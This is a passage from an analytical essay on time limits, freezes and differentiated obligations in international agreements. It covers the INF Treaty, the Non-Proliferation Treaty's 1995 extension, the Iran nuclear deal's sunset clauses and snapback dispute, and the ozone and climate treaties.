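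The unilateral pledge was also weak because it covered only the European part of the country, and the Soviets could move mobile missiles back there from farther east. A year later, in a speech transcribed by American Rhetoric, Reagan complained that the number of Soviet warheads had kept rising after Brezhnev's promise.

### How both sides can believe they are behind

When each side is ahead on some measures of nuclear strength and behind on others, counting weapons can't settle who leads overall. That depends on how much each measure matters, which depends on the kind of war one imagines. Large, accurate land-based missiles matter most in a surprise attack on silos, and hidden submarines matter most in retaliation. Military planners also have good reason to worry most about the measure on which they are weakest, because they expect an enemy to attack there. Two honest governments can therefore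 both conclude that they are behind, while less honest ones can choose the measure that supports what they already want to build.

A freeze on one measure favours whichever side leads on the others, because that side can keep exploiting those leads. In 1972 this was the United States, with its MIRVs and bombers. The benefit lasts only until the other side catches up on the unfrozen measures, after which whichever side leads on the frozen one is ahead. The obvious remedy is to freeze every measure. Forsberg's proposal came close to this, but her critics still found some she had left out. Governments negotiating over AI would face the same problem in deciding whether to count chips, trained models or researchers.

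Jackson's remedy of equal numbers works only if both sides agree on what to measure. They may find it easier to agree on what each side needs its forces to do. If both are certain to be able to retaliate after an attack, a difference of several hundred launchers gives neither much power over the other, and a freeze that keeps the difference in place preserves little advantage. This was the strongest part of the campaign's case, but it applied less well to Western Europe, whose governments were not sure that the United States would risk its own cities for theirs.

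### The treaty of 1987

In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the planned deployment of American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped all its intermediate-range missiles. This "zero option" set the same limit for both sides, but to meet it the Soviet Union had to destroy hundreds of missiles, while NATO only had to cancel a planned deployment. Moscow refused, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in late 1983.

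The two governments resumed arms talks in 1985, after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

Reagan's defenders see this as proof that he was right to refuse a freeze, because NATO gave Moscow a reason to give up the SS-20 by deploying its own missiles. George Bush went further. ZNetwork quotes him as saying that the Cold War would still be going on if the country had listened to the "nuclear freezers."

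Wittner gives much of the credit to the protesters. Reagan's security adviser Robert McFarlane recalled that the White House treated the freeze campaign as a serious threat to its weapons programme and to Reagan's re-election. From April 1982 Reagan said repeatedly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983, as protests spread, he told his secretary of state that he might propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Wittner adds that Gorbachev met leaders of the Western peace movement and absorbed many of their ideas. At a Wilson Center discussion of Wittner's work, a former State Department historian and a retired arms negotiator accepted his broad argument but disagreed with him on important points.

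The dates support only part of this. Reagan announced the zero option four months before the freeze reached Congress, so the American campaign can't have been its main cause. European opinion is a more likely cause. The History News Network quotes Reagan's recollection that his first secretary of state, Alexander Haig, wanted early talks partly because of growing support in Europe for unilateral disarmament. The American campaign more plausibly affected what came later, by making it politically damaging for Reagan to look uninterested in an agreement.

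Deployment alone did not produce the treaty either. The Soviets first responded by walking out of the talks, which moved forward only after the leadership in Moscow changed. Gorbachev also made concessions without getting equal ones in return, including a unilateral halt to nuclear testing, so he might have given up the SS-20 anyway. Still, a freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles in place and NATO with nothing similar to trade for them, so refusing it probably helped produce a treaty that removed both sides' missiles. This supports Reagan's argument about incentives in Europe more than his claim that the Soviet Union was ahead overall. He also could not have known in 1982 that a leader like Gorbachev would take power three years later.

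## Time limits in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Iran nuclear deal

The United States found it easier to accept fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union in 1972 because the agreement would last only five years. Some states without nuclear weapons wanted similar protection in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They got part of it, since the treaty required its members to decide after 25 years how long it should continue, and in 1995 the members made it permanent. Iran got end dates for most of the limits it accepted in 2015, but the United States left that agreement before any of its main limits had expired.

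### What an end date gains and costs

An end date caps what a trailing state can lose. In the earlier example, the trailing state would overtake the leader in the sixth year without an agreement. A five-year standstill postpones this to the eleventh year, and a permanent one prevents it. The end date also forces a review, at which the leader has to defend its record. If the limits lapse unless they are renewed, the leader must offer something to keep them.

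An expiry date also has disadvantages. Temporary restraint is worth less to the leader, so the leader will offer less in return for it. Both sides have reason to prepare for the expiry by developing whatever the agreement doesn't restrict, and as the date approaches they have less future cooperation to lose by cheating. Japan's naval leaders were already planning in 1930 for when the naval limits expired in 1936.

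End dates are nevertheless common. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos describes a random sample of treaties in *The Continent of International Law* (2016). Just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones had end dates. According to another of her studies, about half of security treaties do too, and they last five years on average.

### A trial period before a permanent commitment

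Koremenos (2001), in *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, explains end dates as a way for states to learn before they commit themselves. In her model, two states know the total gain from an agreement, *g*, but not how it will be divided in practice. They bargain over expected shares, *m* for the first state and *g* − *m* for the second. The outcomes in each period, measured from what each state could expect without an agreement, are:

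- First state: *m* + *e* + *u*₁
- Second state: *g* − (*m* + *e*) + *u*₂

Here *e* is a one-time shock that shifts part of the gain from one state to the other for as long as the agreement lasts. The *u* terms are noise that changes every period and is unrelated to the agreement. Each state sees only its total outcome, so it has to work out over time how much of that outcome comes from *e*.

In her simulations the total gain is 8 each period, the expected shares are 4 each, and the shock is −2, 0 or 2. If the shock is 2 and there is no noise, a two-period agreement gives the first state 6 each period and the second state 2, for totals of 12 and 4. If the agreement ends after one period, the states can reset the shares to 4 each, and the totals become 10 and 6, minus the cost of renegotiating. States that dislike risk will accept this cost if the shock could be large enough. Noise reduces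 the value of renegotiating because it hides the shock, and in a version of the model with many periods it also makes the best trial period longer.

Koremenos argues that the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits this pattern of a long trial followed by a permanent agreement. In 1968 the non-nuclear states did not know who would join, whether inspections would hurt their civil industries, or how hard the nuclear powers would try to disarm. She adds that only the non-nuclear states could "lose big", by giving up the bomb in a world where others kept it. This would explain why many non-nuclear states wanted a trial period while the nuclear powers wanted permanence from the start.

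The model's weakest assumption for a freeze is that bargaining power stays constant, so that renegotiation restores the original shares. Koremenos acknowledges that a state that did better than expected might have more bargaining power the second time and get better terms. This may be a minor problem in a trade agreement, but an arms limit directly affects how much power each side has. A trailing state that has built nothing for 25 years may have fewer engineers and a worse alternative to renewal than it had when it signed.

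### How the treaty got a 25-year term

The American draft of 1965 and the joint superpower draft of August 1967 both gave the treaty unlimited duration. Shaker's history of the negotiations, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980), reports that supporters of unlimited duration expected a fixed-term treaty to disintegrate when the term ended. William Foster, head of the American arms control agency, told Congress that any deadline would give nations an incentive to consider acquiring nuclear weapons.

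Much of the resistance came from American allies. West Germany feared falling behind in civil nuclear technology. Italy worried about the balance of power in Europe, where Britain and France would keep their bombs. *Networked Nonproliferation*, Onderco's history of how the treaty became permanent, quotes the Italian delegate Roberto Caracciolo comparing unlimited duration to an "iron corset" that might burst as conditions changed. Neutral Switzerland objected that non-nuclear states could not commit themselves indefinitely if the nuclear powers failed to limit their own arms.

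Italy had already been seeking regular opportunities to leave the treaty. A July 1967 document in the National Security Archive contains an Italian formula under which states would confirm their membership by raising no objection after a review conference. That autumn Italy proposed that the treaty last a set number of years and then renew automatically for equal periods, except for governments that gave six months' notice. Italy's delegate, Caracciolo, left the number blank so that other delegations could suggest one.

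According to Shaker, Italy wanted this right mainly because it thought that an ordinary right to leave at the end of each term would give the nuclear powers the most effective inducement to disarm. The treaty already let a state leave in an emergency, but using that clause would be dramatic and might lead other states to leave.

In January 1968 the superpowers offered a compromise, which became Article X.2. After 25 years, a conference would decide by majority whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". Spain preferred 20 years, and West Germany reportedly wanted five or ten. Brazil and India complained that the clause would legitimise 25 years of unrestricted growth in the nuclear powers' arsenals. Italy accepted the 25 years but again asked that each state have the right to leave at the end. Canada and the United States objected that departing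 states would not have to explain their decision to the Security Council, and the Soviet Union had also opposed an easy exit.

The allies therefore got their time limit without the right that would have made it a strong threat. Shaker notes that the conference apparently had no legal power to end the treaty. A dissatisfied majority could at most choose one further fixed period, after which the treaty might lapse. A state in the minority would stay bound unless it could invoke an emergency. Article X.2 was weaker than a sunset clause because it required the parties to choose an extension and did not end the treaty if they failed to choose one.

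### How the treaty became permanent in 1995

By 1995 the allies who had demanded the time limit no longer opposed making the treaty permanent. Onderco attributes this partly to American military assistance and nuclear guarantees, and partly to a change in attitudes, especially in Germany, that made nuclear weapons seem undesirable. The opposition now came from the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members mainly asked whether the nuclear powers had disarmed.

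Indonesia and several other non-aligned states wanted to extend the treaty for a series of 25-year periods. Each new period would either need a majority vote (the "green light" version) or begin automatically unless a majority stopped it (the "red light" version). Another proposal made the extension conditional on progress in disarmament.

None of these attracted enough support. Koremenos cites interviews with delegates which suggest that essentially every government came to the conference in New York wanting some extension. By the third week, Canada had collected signatures from at least 90 parties, more than half the total, for an indefinite extension. But the parties could not agree on a voting procedure. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala, avoided this dispute by seeking consensus that a majority existed. In the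 official record (United Nations, 1995), he told delegates that the majority was clear and a vote was therefore unnecessary. Nobody objected, and on 11 May the treaty became permanent.

Permanence was part of a package of three decisions. One strengthened the review process, with preparatory meetings in most years between conferences. Another set out principles and objectives, including a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and early talks on ending the production of bomb material. South Africa had proposed such principles in the first week. It had credibility with both sides because it was a new member of the Non-Aligned Movement and had built nuclear bombs and dismantled them. It supported permanence but did not regard the treaty as fair. Minty (1995) explained South Africa's position soon afterwards in *The South African concept on nukes*, writing that the treaty had given the nuclear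 powers a virtual monopoly.

Arab states had the further concern that Israel had nuclear weapons and remained outside the treaty. The conference also adopted a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995* judges that the conference could not have extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote if it had not addressed this issue.

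The conference extended the treaty indefinitely without a vote, but some governments insist that they joined no consensus for permanence. The parties also still dispute whether permanence depends on the decisions on review and principles. Many argue that it does, because the conference adopted those decisions first. The nuclear powers and their allies treat each decision as independent, so in their view breaking the promises on disarmament would not affect the extension.

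The approaching deadline did produce concessions. In April 1995 the five nuclear powers renewed their assurances to non-nuclear states, and the test ban treaty opened for signature the following year. The effect was weaker after the decision. China tested a nuclear device four days later, and in June France announced it would resume testing, although both stopped in 1996. The test ban has still not entered into force, and negotiations on bomb material have made no progress.

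According to Koremenos, the argument that prevailed was Canada's claim that indefinite duration would hold the nuclear powers permanently accountable for disarmament. It was a poor argument, since a permanent duty is of little use without a way to enforce it. Non-nuclear states came to see permanence as a concession for which they had not received all they were due in return. Du Preez wrote 26 years later, in *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, that the parties were at least as divided as when they made "solemn promises" to secure the extension.

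Koremenos is right that non-nuclear states had learned much in the treaty's favour during the trial. Civil nuclear trade had flourished, membership was almost universal, and few countries had acquired the bomb. These were good reasons to extend the treaty, but states could have done so without giving up every later decision on its duration. Another 25-year period would have made the nuclear powers seek a majority again in 2020. Their need for votes had brought some concessions in 1995 and would probably have brought some more. The leverage would have been modest, though, because most non-nuclear states also wanted their neighbours to stay bound, and a repeated deadline would have put that in doubt.

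Foster had feared a rush to build bombs before 1995, but none happened. This is only weak evidence against his argument, since almost everyone expected the treaty to continue.

### The limits Iran accepted in 2015

Iran is a non-nuclear party to the treaty, but other governments suspected that its civil nuclear programme was a route to a bomb. In July 2015 it agreed the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran agreed to accept stricter limits than the treaty imposes in return for relief from sanctions. Most of the limits concerned uranium enrichment, which Iran does with centrifuges. Power reactors typically need uranium with a few per cent of the isotope uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium has about 90% or more.

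The schedule below combines analyses by the Bipartisan Policy Center, an American think tank, with the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015).

| Duration | Main limits |
|---|---|
| 8 years | No stockpiling of advanced centrifuges; UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme |
| 10 years | 6,104 installed centrifuges, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium |
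| 15 years | Enrichment to no more than 3.67%; a stockpile of no more than 300 kg; enrichment only at Natanz |
| 20 years | IAEA surveillance of key centrifuge parts |
| 25 years | IAEA monitoring of uranium ore processing |
| Permanent | No seeking, developing or acquiring nuclear weapons |

Iran had more than 19,000 centrifuges installed in July 2015, about 10,200 of them enriching uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* estimates that the deal's limits raised the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from two or three months to twelve. This margin would last more than a decade.

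Iran needed the special limits to end because it claimed the same right to civil nuclear technology as other non-nuclear states. Permanent limits would have placed it in a third class, below the treaty's other non-nuclear members. With end dates, its leaders could describe the limits as a temporary way to restore confidence. Under the agreement, the other powers would eventually treat Iran's programme like that of any other non-nuclear party if the deal was carried out successfully. The end dates were part of what Iran received in return for accepting the limits, along with sanctions relief.

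### American criticism and the 2018 withdrawal

American critics objected to this feature. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Timeline* pointed out that from the eighth year Iran could build and stockpile centrifuges up to 17 times as efficient as those it was running, and that in the tenth year it could begin enriching with advanced machines. In its longer analysis, the Center warned that this stockpile, which Iran could build without breaking any of the limits, would give it a "surge capacity" as soon as the initial period ended.

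This was a serious objection to the schedule, but a weaker one to the agreement as a whole. Without the JCPOA, Iran might have installed advanced centrifuges earlier. After the agreement's limits expired, Iran would still have been subject to IAEA inspections and bound by its promise not to build weapons, and the United States could still have imposed sanctions or used force. The critics' best reply is that Iran would have been richer and technically more advanced by then, so those options would have been less effective.

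President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He called the sunset provisions unacceptable and also objected to Iran's missiles and its conduct in the Middle East. He had attacked the deal since his first election campaign, so permanent limits might not have saved it. But the end dates made the deal harder to defend in Washington, because its supporters had to argue for restrictions that Iran would later be free to exceed.

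The withdrawal brought the limits to an end much sooner. Iran began breaching its obligations in July 2019, starting with the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level, which should have lasted until about 2031. USIP's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* notes that many of the end dates were obsolete by 2023, when the first major ones arrived. In July 2022, the head of the IAEA warned that Iran's programme was "galloping ahead" and that his inspectors could see very little of it.

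### The dispute over whether the sanctions resolution expired

Security Council Resolution 2231, which endorsed the JCPOA in 2015, was due to expire on 18 October 2025. Until then, a party to the deal could trigger "snapback" by accusing Iran of serious non-compliance. The old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that decision, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return by themselves.

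Britain, France and Germany started the procedure in August 2025, two months after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. They had a strong reason to act before the approaching date, because any later attempt to restore sanctions would have needed a new resolution that Russia or China could veto. The sanctions returned in late September. According to the encyclopedia entry *Iran nuclear deal*, Iran declared the agreement terminated on 18 October.

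Russia and China deny that the sanctions returned and maintain that all UN measures against Iran ended under the deal. *Russia, China reject Western push to use UNSC against Iran* (2026), a report by the Iranian state media outlet Press TV, also treats the resolution as expired. The Western governments hold that snapback restored the older sanctions before the resolution could expire.

The disagreement has made enforcement difficult. A panel of experts was supposed to monitor the restored sanctions, but the Council never agreed on its members. On 17 September 2026 Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, with eleven members voting in favour and two abstaining (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). A week earlier the IAEA had referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Kossaify, 2026, *UN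 sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). By October the United States was seeking a new multilateral monitoring body (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

Washington and Tehran have also been negotiating directly. In June 2026, after more than three months of war, they concluded a memorandum that opened 60 days of talks, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026). American officials said the draft required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, and would waive sanctions without permanently ending them (AP, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* reports that by November, Iran's security chief had repeated that the country would not send its enriched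 uranium abroad as part of any deal.

Eight years after Trump rejected temporary limits, his negotiators were reportedly discussing them again. According to Iran Herald's *Chance for Peace*, CBS News reported in June that Iran would stop enriching uranium for 15 to 20 years under the proposed replacement for the 2015 deal. This would be much stricter than the 2015 cap, which allowed enrichment to 3.67%.

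### Why the stronger states opposed both end dates

In both cases, the end date was more useful to the weaker side, and stronger states tried to remove it. The nuclear powers removed the Non-Proliferation Treaty's end date in 1995 because they could win a majority and because the non-nuclear states also wanted the treaty to continue. The non-nuclear states lost a source of leverage but kept the treaty's other benefits. The United States could not remove the Iran deal's end dates without Iran's agreement, so Trump left the deal. Iran lost most of the promised sanctions relief, and the United States lost the limits on Iran's nuclear programme.

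The default outcome if the parties fail to agree matters as much as the date itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow the 1995 conference to end it, so the nuclear powers had little reason to fear a refusal to extend. Iran's limits, by contrast, would have lapsed without anyone's approval. An IAEA finding that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use could have brought some of the dates forward, but an unfavourable finding would not have delayed them.

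A compromise would be to end the limits on schedule unless an independent inspectorate found that the trailing state had failed a test agreed in advance. This would give the leader some protection against an automatic expiry without letting it extend the limits whenever it liked. Getting other powers to accept the inspectorate's finding would be hard. Resolution 2231 kept the veto from blocking the return of sanctions, but Russia and China could still use their vetoes a year later to stop independent experts from monitoring the sanctions.

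## Later deadlines and payments in the ozone and climate treaties

Most of Iran's limits had end dates, whereas the ozone treaty's limits are permanent but give poorer countries more time to meet them. The treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. CFCs were cheap, safe to handle and useful in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. Rich countries had used most of them, and poorer countries were only starting to use them.

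Rich countries could not protect the ozone layer alone. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, cites an estimate, made at the time, that India and China would account for a third of the world's CFC consumption by 2008.

### The first offer to poorer countries

*Article 5*, from the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, reproduces the original terms. A developing country qualified for special treatment if it used less than 0.3 kg of the listed chemicals per person each year. It could start making cuts ten years later than rich countries, and until then its consumption could grow, up to the same 0.3 kg. This allowed developing countries to catch up partway, but the limit was well below the leading countries' consumption per person.

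Rich countries had to halve their use of CFCs from the 1986 level by 1999, so one that had used 1 kg per person would fall to 0.5 kg. A developing country could rise to 0.3 kg but would later have to halve that to 0.15 kg, 70% below the rich country. The treaty would have fixed a ratio of 10 to 3, less favourable to the developing country than the ratio Japan accepted in 1922 was to Japan. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records a complaint about a gap of exactly this size. A delegate from a developing country added that CFC quotas had forced the country to turn investors away.

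On compensation, members of the original treaty promised only to "facilitate" aid, credits and access to substitutes, and named no sum. Under Article 4, they also agreed to stop trading in the chemicals with countries that stayed out (Centre for International Law, *1987 Montreal Protocol*, 1987).

These terms did not persuade India or China. Countries that had to import CFCs had good reason to join, but DeSombre points out that India and China could make their own and might have formed a separate trading bloc with others outside the treaty. Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users in the developing world to join before the 1990 negotiations in London.

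### The London bargain of 1990

By June 1990 it was clear that halving CFC production would not save the ozone layer. The members agreed in London that rich countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, a date they later moved to 1996, and that Article 5 countries would stop by 2010. Because every country would now end at zero, the permanent ratio disappeared and only the difference in timing remained.

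They also created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs" (Article 10 of the treaty). If a factory needs new equipment to make refrigerators without CFCs, the fund covers the extra cost of the switch but not what the factory would have spent anyway. Seven rich and seven developing countries sit on the committee that runs the fund. If they cannot agree, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group, so neither group can impose its terms on the other.

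India and China had made money and technology conditions of joining. India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, told parliament that the conference had "largely accepted" India's argument that what developing countries did would depend on adequate finance and the transfer of substitutes (Rajya Sabha, *Written Answers to Questions*, 1990).

The current Article 5 states that developing countries' ability to comply will depend on the money and technology they receive. If a country has taken all practicable steps but still cannot comply because this help fell short, it may notify the Secretariat. The members then decide what to do at their next meeting, and until then nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against that country. The states without nuclear weapons had no such remedy when the nuclear powers neglected disarmament.

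India's delegate said the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries, but the new text met many of her government's concerns. China's delegate also promised to recommend joining. The donors' offers had depended partly on whether such countries joined. Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher had said Britain would give at least $9 million, and $15 million if other major consumers joined. In June 1991 China announced that it would join, and Hansard (1991) reports that the members enlarged the fund to $200 million at the same meeting. India followed in 1992.

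Scholars disagree about how much the trade ban contributed. DeSombre credits the fund, because the ban had already failed to bring in the big producers. The economist Scott Barrett gives the ban more weight. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, which draws mainly on Barrett, reports that India joined both for the payments and because its potential export market was shrinking. The two explanations are compatible, since each country that the fund attracted left fewer customers outside the treaty. Still, the timing suggests that the money was decisive, because India and China changed their position only once it was offered.

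In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett assumes that states usually care only about their own interests, so a treaty has to make it in their interest to cooperate. In *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, Barrett (2009) argues that the payments leave a developing country no worse off than it would be without the treaty, while the trade ban makes staying out worse than joining. He considers the threat of the ban legitimate because it enforces fair terms that every party had a voice in making.

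This seems right for the 1990 treaty but not for the 1987 one, which included the threatened penalty but not the payments. Once the fund was in place, the bargain was acceptable even compared with having no agreement and no penalty.

### What rich countries paid and what poorer countries gave up

During the ten-year delay, developing countries had little reason to hold down their use, because their limits would start from their average use in 1995 to 1997 and the fund would pay for the later conversion. DeSombre reports that the major producers among them increased their use throughout the period. In 1996 China applied for money to convert a plant making halons, which are used to put out fires, while it was building others to raise its output. The fund's committee stopped such payments and refused to pay for converting or closing any plant built after August 1995.

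By the late 1990s China made 90% of the world's halons. DeSombre worried that this growing capacity would let developing countries demand more money or refuse to stop production. Malaysia had already said it would need more funding to phase out CFCs on schedule.

According to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*, developing countries have completely phased out CFCs, halons and three other groups of chemicals, and should phase out HCFCs, which are weaker substitutes, by 2030. Compliance was not perfect. In 2018 scientists reported unexpected new emissions of one CFC. Later work traced much of the increase to eastern China, but the emissions soon fell again.

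| Multilateral Fund, 1991 to 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Pledged by donors | $5.14 billion |
| Approved for projects | $4.49 billion |
| Paid out | $3.90 billion |
| Developing countries assisted | 144 |
| Production and consumption phased out, in tonnes weighted by damage to ozone | 510,094 |

The donors mostly kept their promise, though with delays. India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* reports that France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands were behind on their early contributions. *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, from Development Alternatives in India, attributes long delays and financial losses to the central approval of even minor decisions. But the pledges came to only about $150 million a year, which a group of rich countries could easily afford.

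### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFCs too. This time they divided the developing countries into two groups. China joined the group with earlier deadlines, and India joined the one with later deadlines, along with Pakistan, Iran and several Gulf states. In *Growing Apart*, Yang (2023) treats the split between China and India as part of a wider divergence among developing countries on environmental issues.

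| | Most rich countries | Most developing countries, including China | India and others in the later group |
|---|---|---|---|
| First limit | 10% cut in 2019 | Freeze in 2024 | Freeze in 2028 |
| First cut for developing countries | – | 10% in 2029 | 10% in 2032 |
| Final level, as share of own baseline | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |
| Years that set the HFC part of the baseline | 2011 to 2013 | 2020 to 2022 | 2024 to 2026 |

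Both groups of developing countries may add 65% of their HCFC baseline to their average HFC use, which leaves some room to grow even after the freeze. But unlike the CFC limits, the final HFC limits are above zero and depend on each country's past use, so Kigali partly grandfathers existing use even though it gives poorer countries later deadlines.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that 175 of the protocol's 198 parties have ratified the amendment and almost all have met their first targets. World consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023, and consumption in developing countries began to fall that year, just after most of them had finished setting their baselines. Some may have bought or produced extra HFCs to secure a higher limit, though the timing alone does not prove it. Countries had the same incentive with CFCs in the 1990s.

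Funding is now a weaker point. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports an expert panel's estimate that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029. On 7 November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, including $335 million unspent from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That total is about 57% of the lower estimate, though the Secretariat calls it adequate.

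### Kyoto and the Byrd-Hagel vote

The UN climate convention of 1992 adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has a duty to protect the climate but rich countries should do more and act first. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 applied this principle most strongly. It required rich countries and the former Soviet bloc to cut their emissions to an average of about 5% below the 1990 level over the years 2008 to 2012, and it set no limits for developing countries.

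The US Senate had rejected such an arrangement in advance. In July 1997 it voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set limits for rich countries without also requiring specific, scheduled commitments from developing countries in the same period. President Bill Clinton's administration signed Kyoto but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

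This was the leader's counterpart to the entrenchment objection. The senators feared that factories would move to countries without limits, which would eliminate American jobs without doing much for the climate. China's carbon dioxide emissions nearly tripled between 1997 and 2012, and it overtook the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006. Even then, the average American emitted roughly four times as much as the average Chinese person. It was reasonable for the Senate to want some limit on China, but much less reasonable to want an equal cut. The resolution did not demand an equal cut, and a ceiling with room for growth, as in the ozone treaty, might have satisfied its first condition.

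Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that China and India took part in the Kyoto Protocol only because it did not require them to cut emissions. Russia joined with a surplus of emission rights because its industry had shrunk after 1990. Countries that missed their targets were supposed to make up the shortfall, plus a 30% penalty, in the next period, but they could negotiate a looser target for that period or ignore the penalty. Canada's emissions were far above its limit in 2005, and it later left the treaty.

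### Grandfathering against equal shares

Suppose two countries have equal populations and emit 80 and 20 units a year, and they agree to cut the total from 100 to 60. Under grandfathering, each keeps its present share, so they get 48 and 12. If each person has an equal right to emit, they get 30 and 30.

Under grandfathering, both countries would cut their emissions by 40%. One country's citizens could still emit four times as much as the other's, even though the equal percentages look even-handed. Grandfathering also rewards past pollution. Equal shares would let the smaller emitter increase its emissions by half, but the larger one would have to cut its emissions by 62.5%. Doing this at once would mean closing power stations and factories long before the end of their useful lives.

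A compromise is to move gradually from one rule to the other. In this version the total falls steadily over 20 years while the larger emitter's share declines from 80% to 50%.

| Year | Total | Larger emitter's share | Larger emitter | Smaller emitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| 5 | 90 | 72.5% | 65.3 | 24.8 |
| 10 | 80 | 65% | 52 | 28 |
| 15 | 70 | 57.5% | 40.3 | 29.8 |
| 20 | 60 | 50% | 30 | 30 |

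The smaller emitter never has to cut its emissions, and the larger one has two decades to adjust. Over those years the larger emitter releases about 1,060 units and the smaller one about 540. A longer transition would favour the larger emitter even more, so choosing the date also means choosing how much of the lead to preserve.

Trade in emission rights would ease the adjustment. If the smaller country received 30 units but needed only 20, it could sell the other 10. Barrett thinks rich countries would then agree only to weak targets to keep the bill down, because they would pay the market price for every unit they bought, while the ozone fund pays only the actual cost of the change. The fund's method costs donors less, but the recipient only breaks even, whereas a sale could make it richer.

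### Henry Shue's case for differentiation

The philosopher Henry Shue gives three arguments in *Global Environment and International Inequality* (1999) for making rich countries bear the initial costs. First, they created most of the problem and imposed the damage on others without their consent, so they should carry an unequal burden until they have undone the advantage they gained. Second, those with the most resources should normally contribute the most to a common effort. Third, where there is enough for everybody to live decently, the poorest should not have to fall below a decent minimum to help pay for a shared goal.

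Critics object most to the first argument. They point out that people who burned coal in 1900 did not know they were changing the climate, and that today's citizens did not choose what their ancestors did. Shue replies that making somebody pay for damage is different from punishing them for it, and that today's citizens still enjoy the wealth those emissions helped create. Critics also say that poor countries gained medicine and technology from industrialisation. Shue answers that these countries generally had to pay for both.

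His replies refute pure grandfathering, which would turn an advantage gained at others' expense into a permanent right. They do less to establish how much anyone owes for harm that nobody foresaw. The other two arguments do not depend on history and are harder to reject. But they apply less to countries as they grow richer, and a wealthy person in a poor country cannot fairly claim the protection due to the poor.

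Even a treaty that treats large developing countries justly may not stop world emissions from rising if it sets no limits on them. But Shue's arguments are mainly about who should pay, so they do not require exempting anyone. Rich countries could pay for reductions in poorer ones, as they did with CFCs. His case therefore supports the 1990 ozone terms better than those of Kyoto.

### Paris

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every country chooses its own target, whereas earlier climate limits applied to only one group. Each country is supposed to submit a stronger target every five years, but faces no penalty for choosing a weak target or missing it. Barrett notes that India announced plans to double its coal production not long before signing.

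The UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision at the UN climate conference in November 2026, lists 167 parties with new national targets. It projects warming of about 2.6 °C if countries fully carry out their present plans, compared with more than 4 °C in some projections from before the Paris Agreement. The agreement's goal is well below 2 °C. The draft repeats the principle of differentiated responsibilities, but the United States, the largest emitter in history, left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

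Climate finance has followed a similar pattern. Rich countries promised in 2009 to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020, and according to the OECD they first did so in 2022. In 2024 they agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035. Developing countries had asked for $1.3 trillion, and India's negotiator called the agreed text an optical illusion. Rich countries pay into the ozone fund according to the UN scale of assessments, but none has a set share of the climate goal, so it is hard to say which country has failed if the total falls short.

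### Why the ozone terms worked better

Some of the difference comes from the problems themselves. A few chemical companies made most CFCs and were well placed to sell the replacements, while almost every part of a modern economy burns fossil fuels. Barrett adds that ozone loss harms all countries, mainly through skin cancer, but gradual warming hurts some much more than others. The legal scholar Sunstein (2007) argues that the American government saw large benefits and modest costs for its own citizens in the Montreal Protocol, and the opposite in Kyoto.

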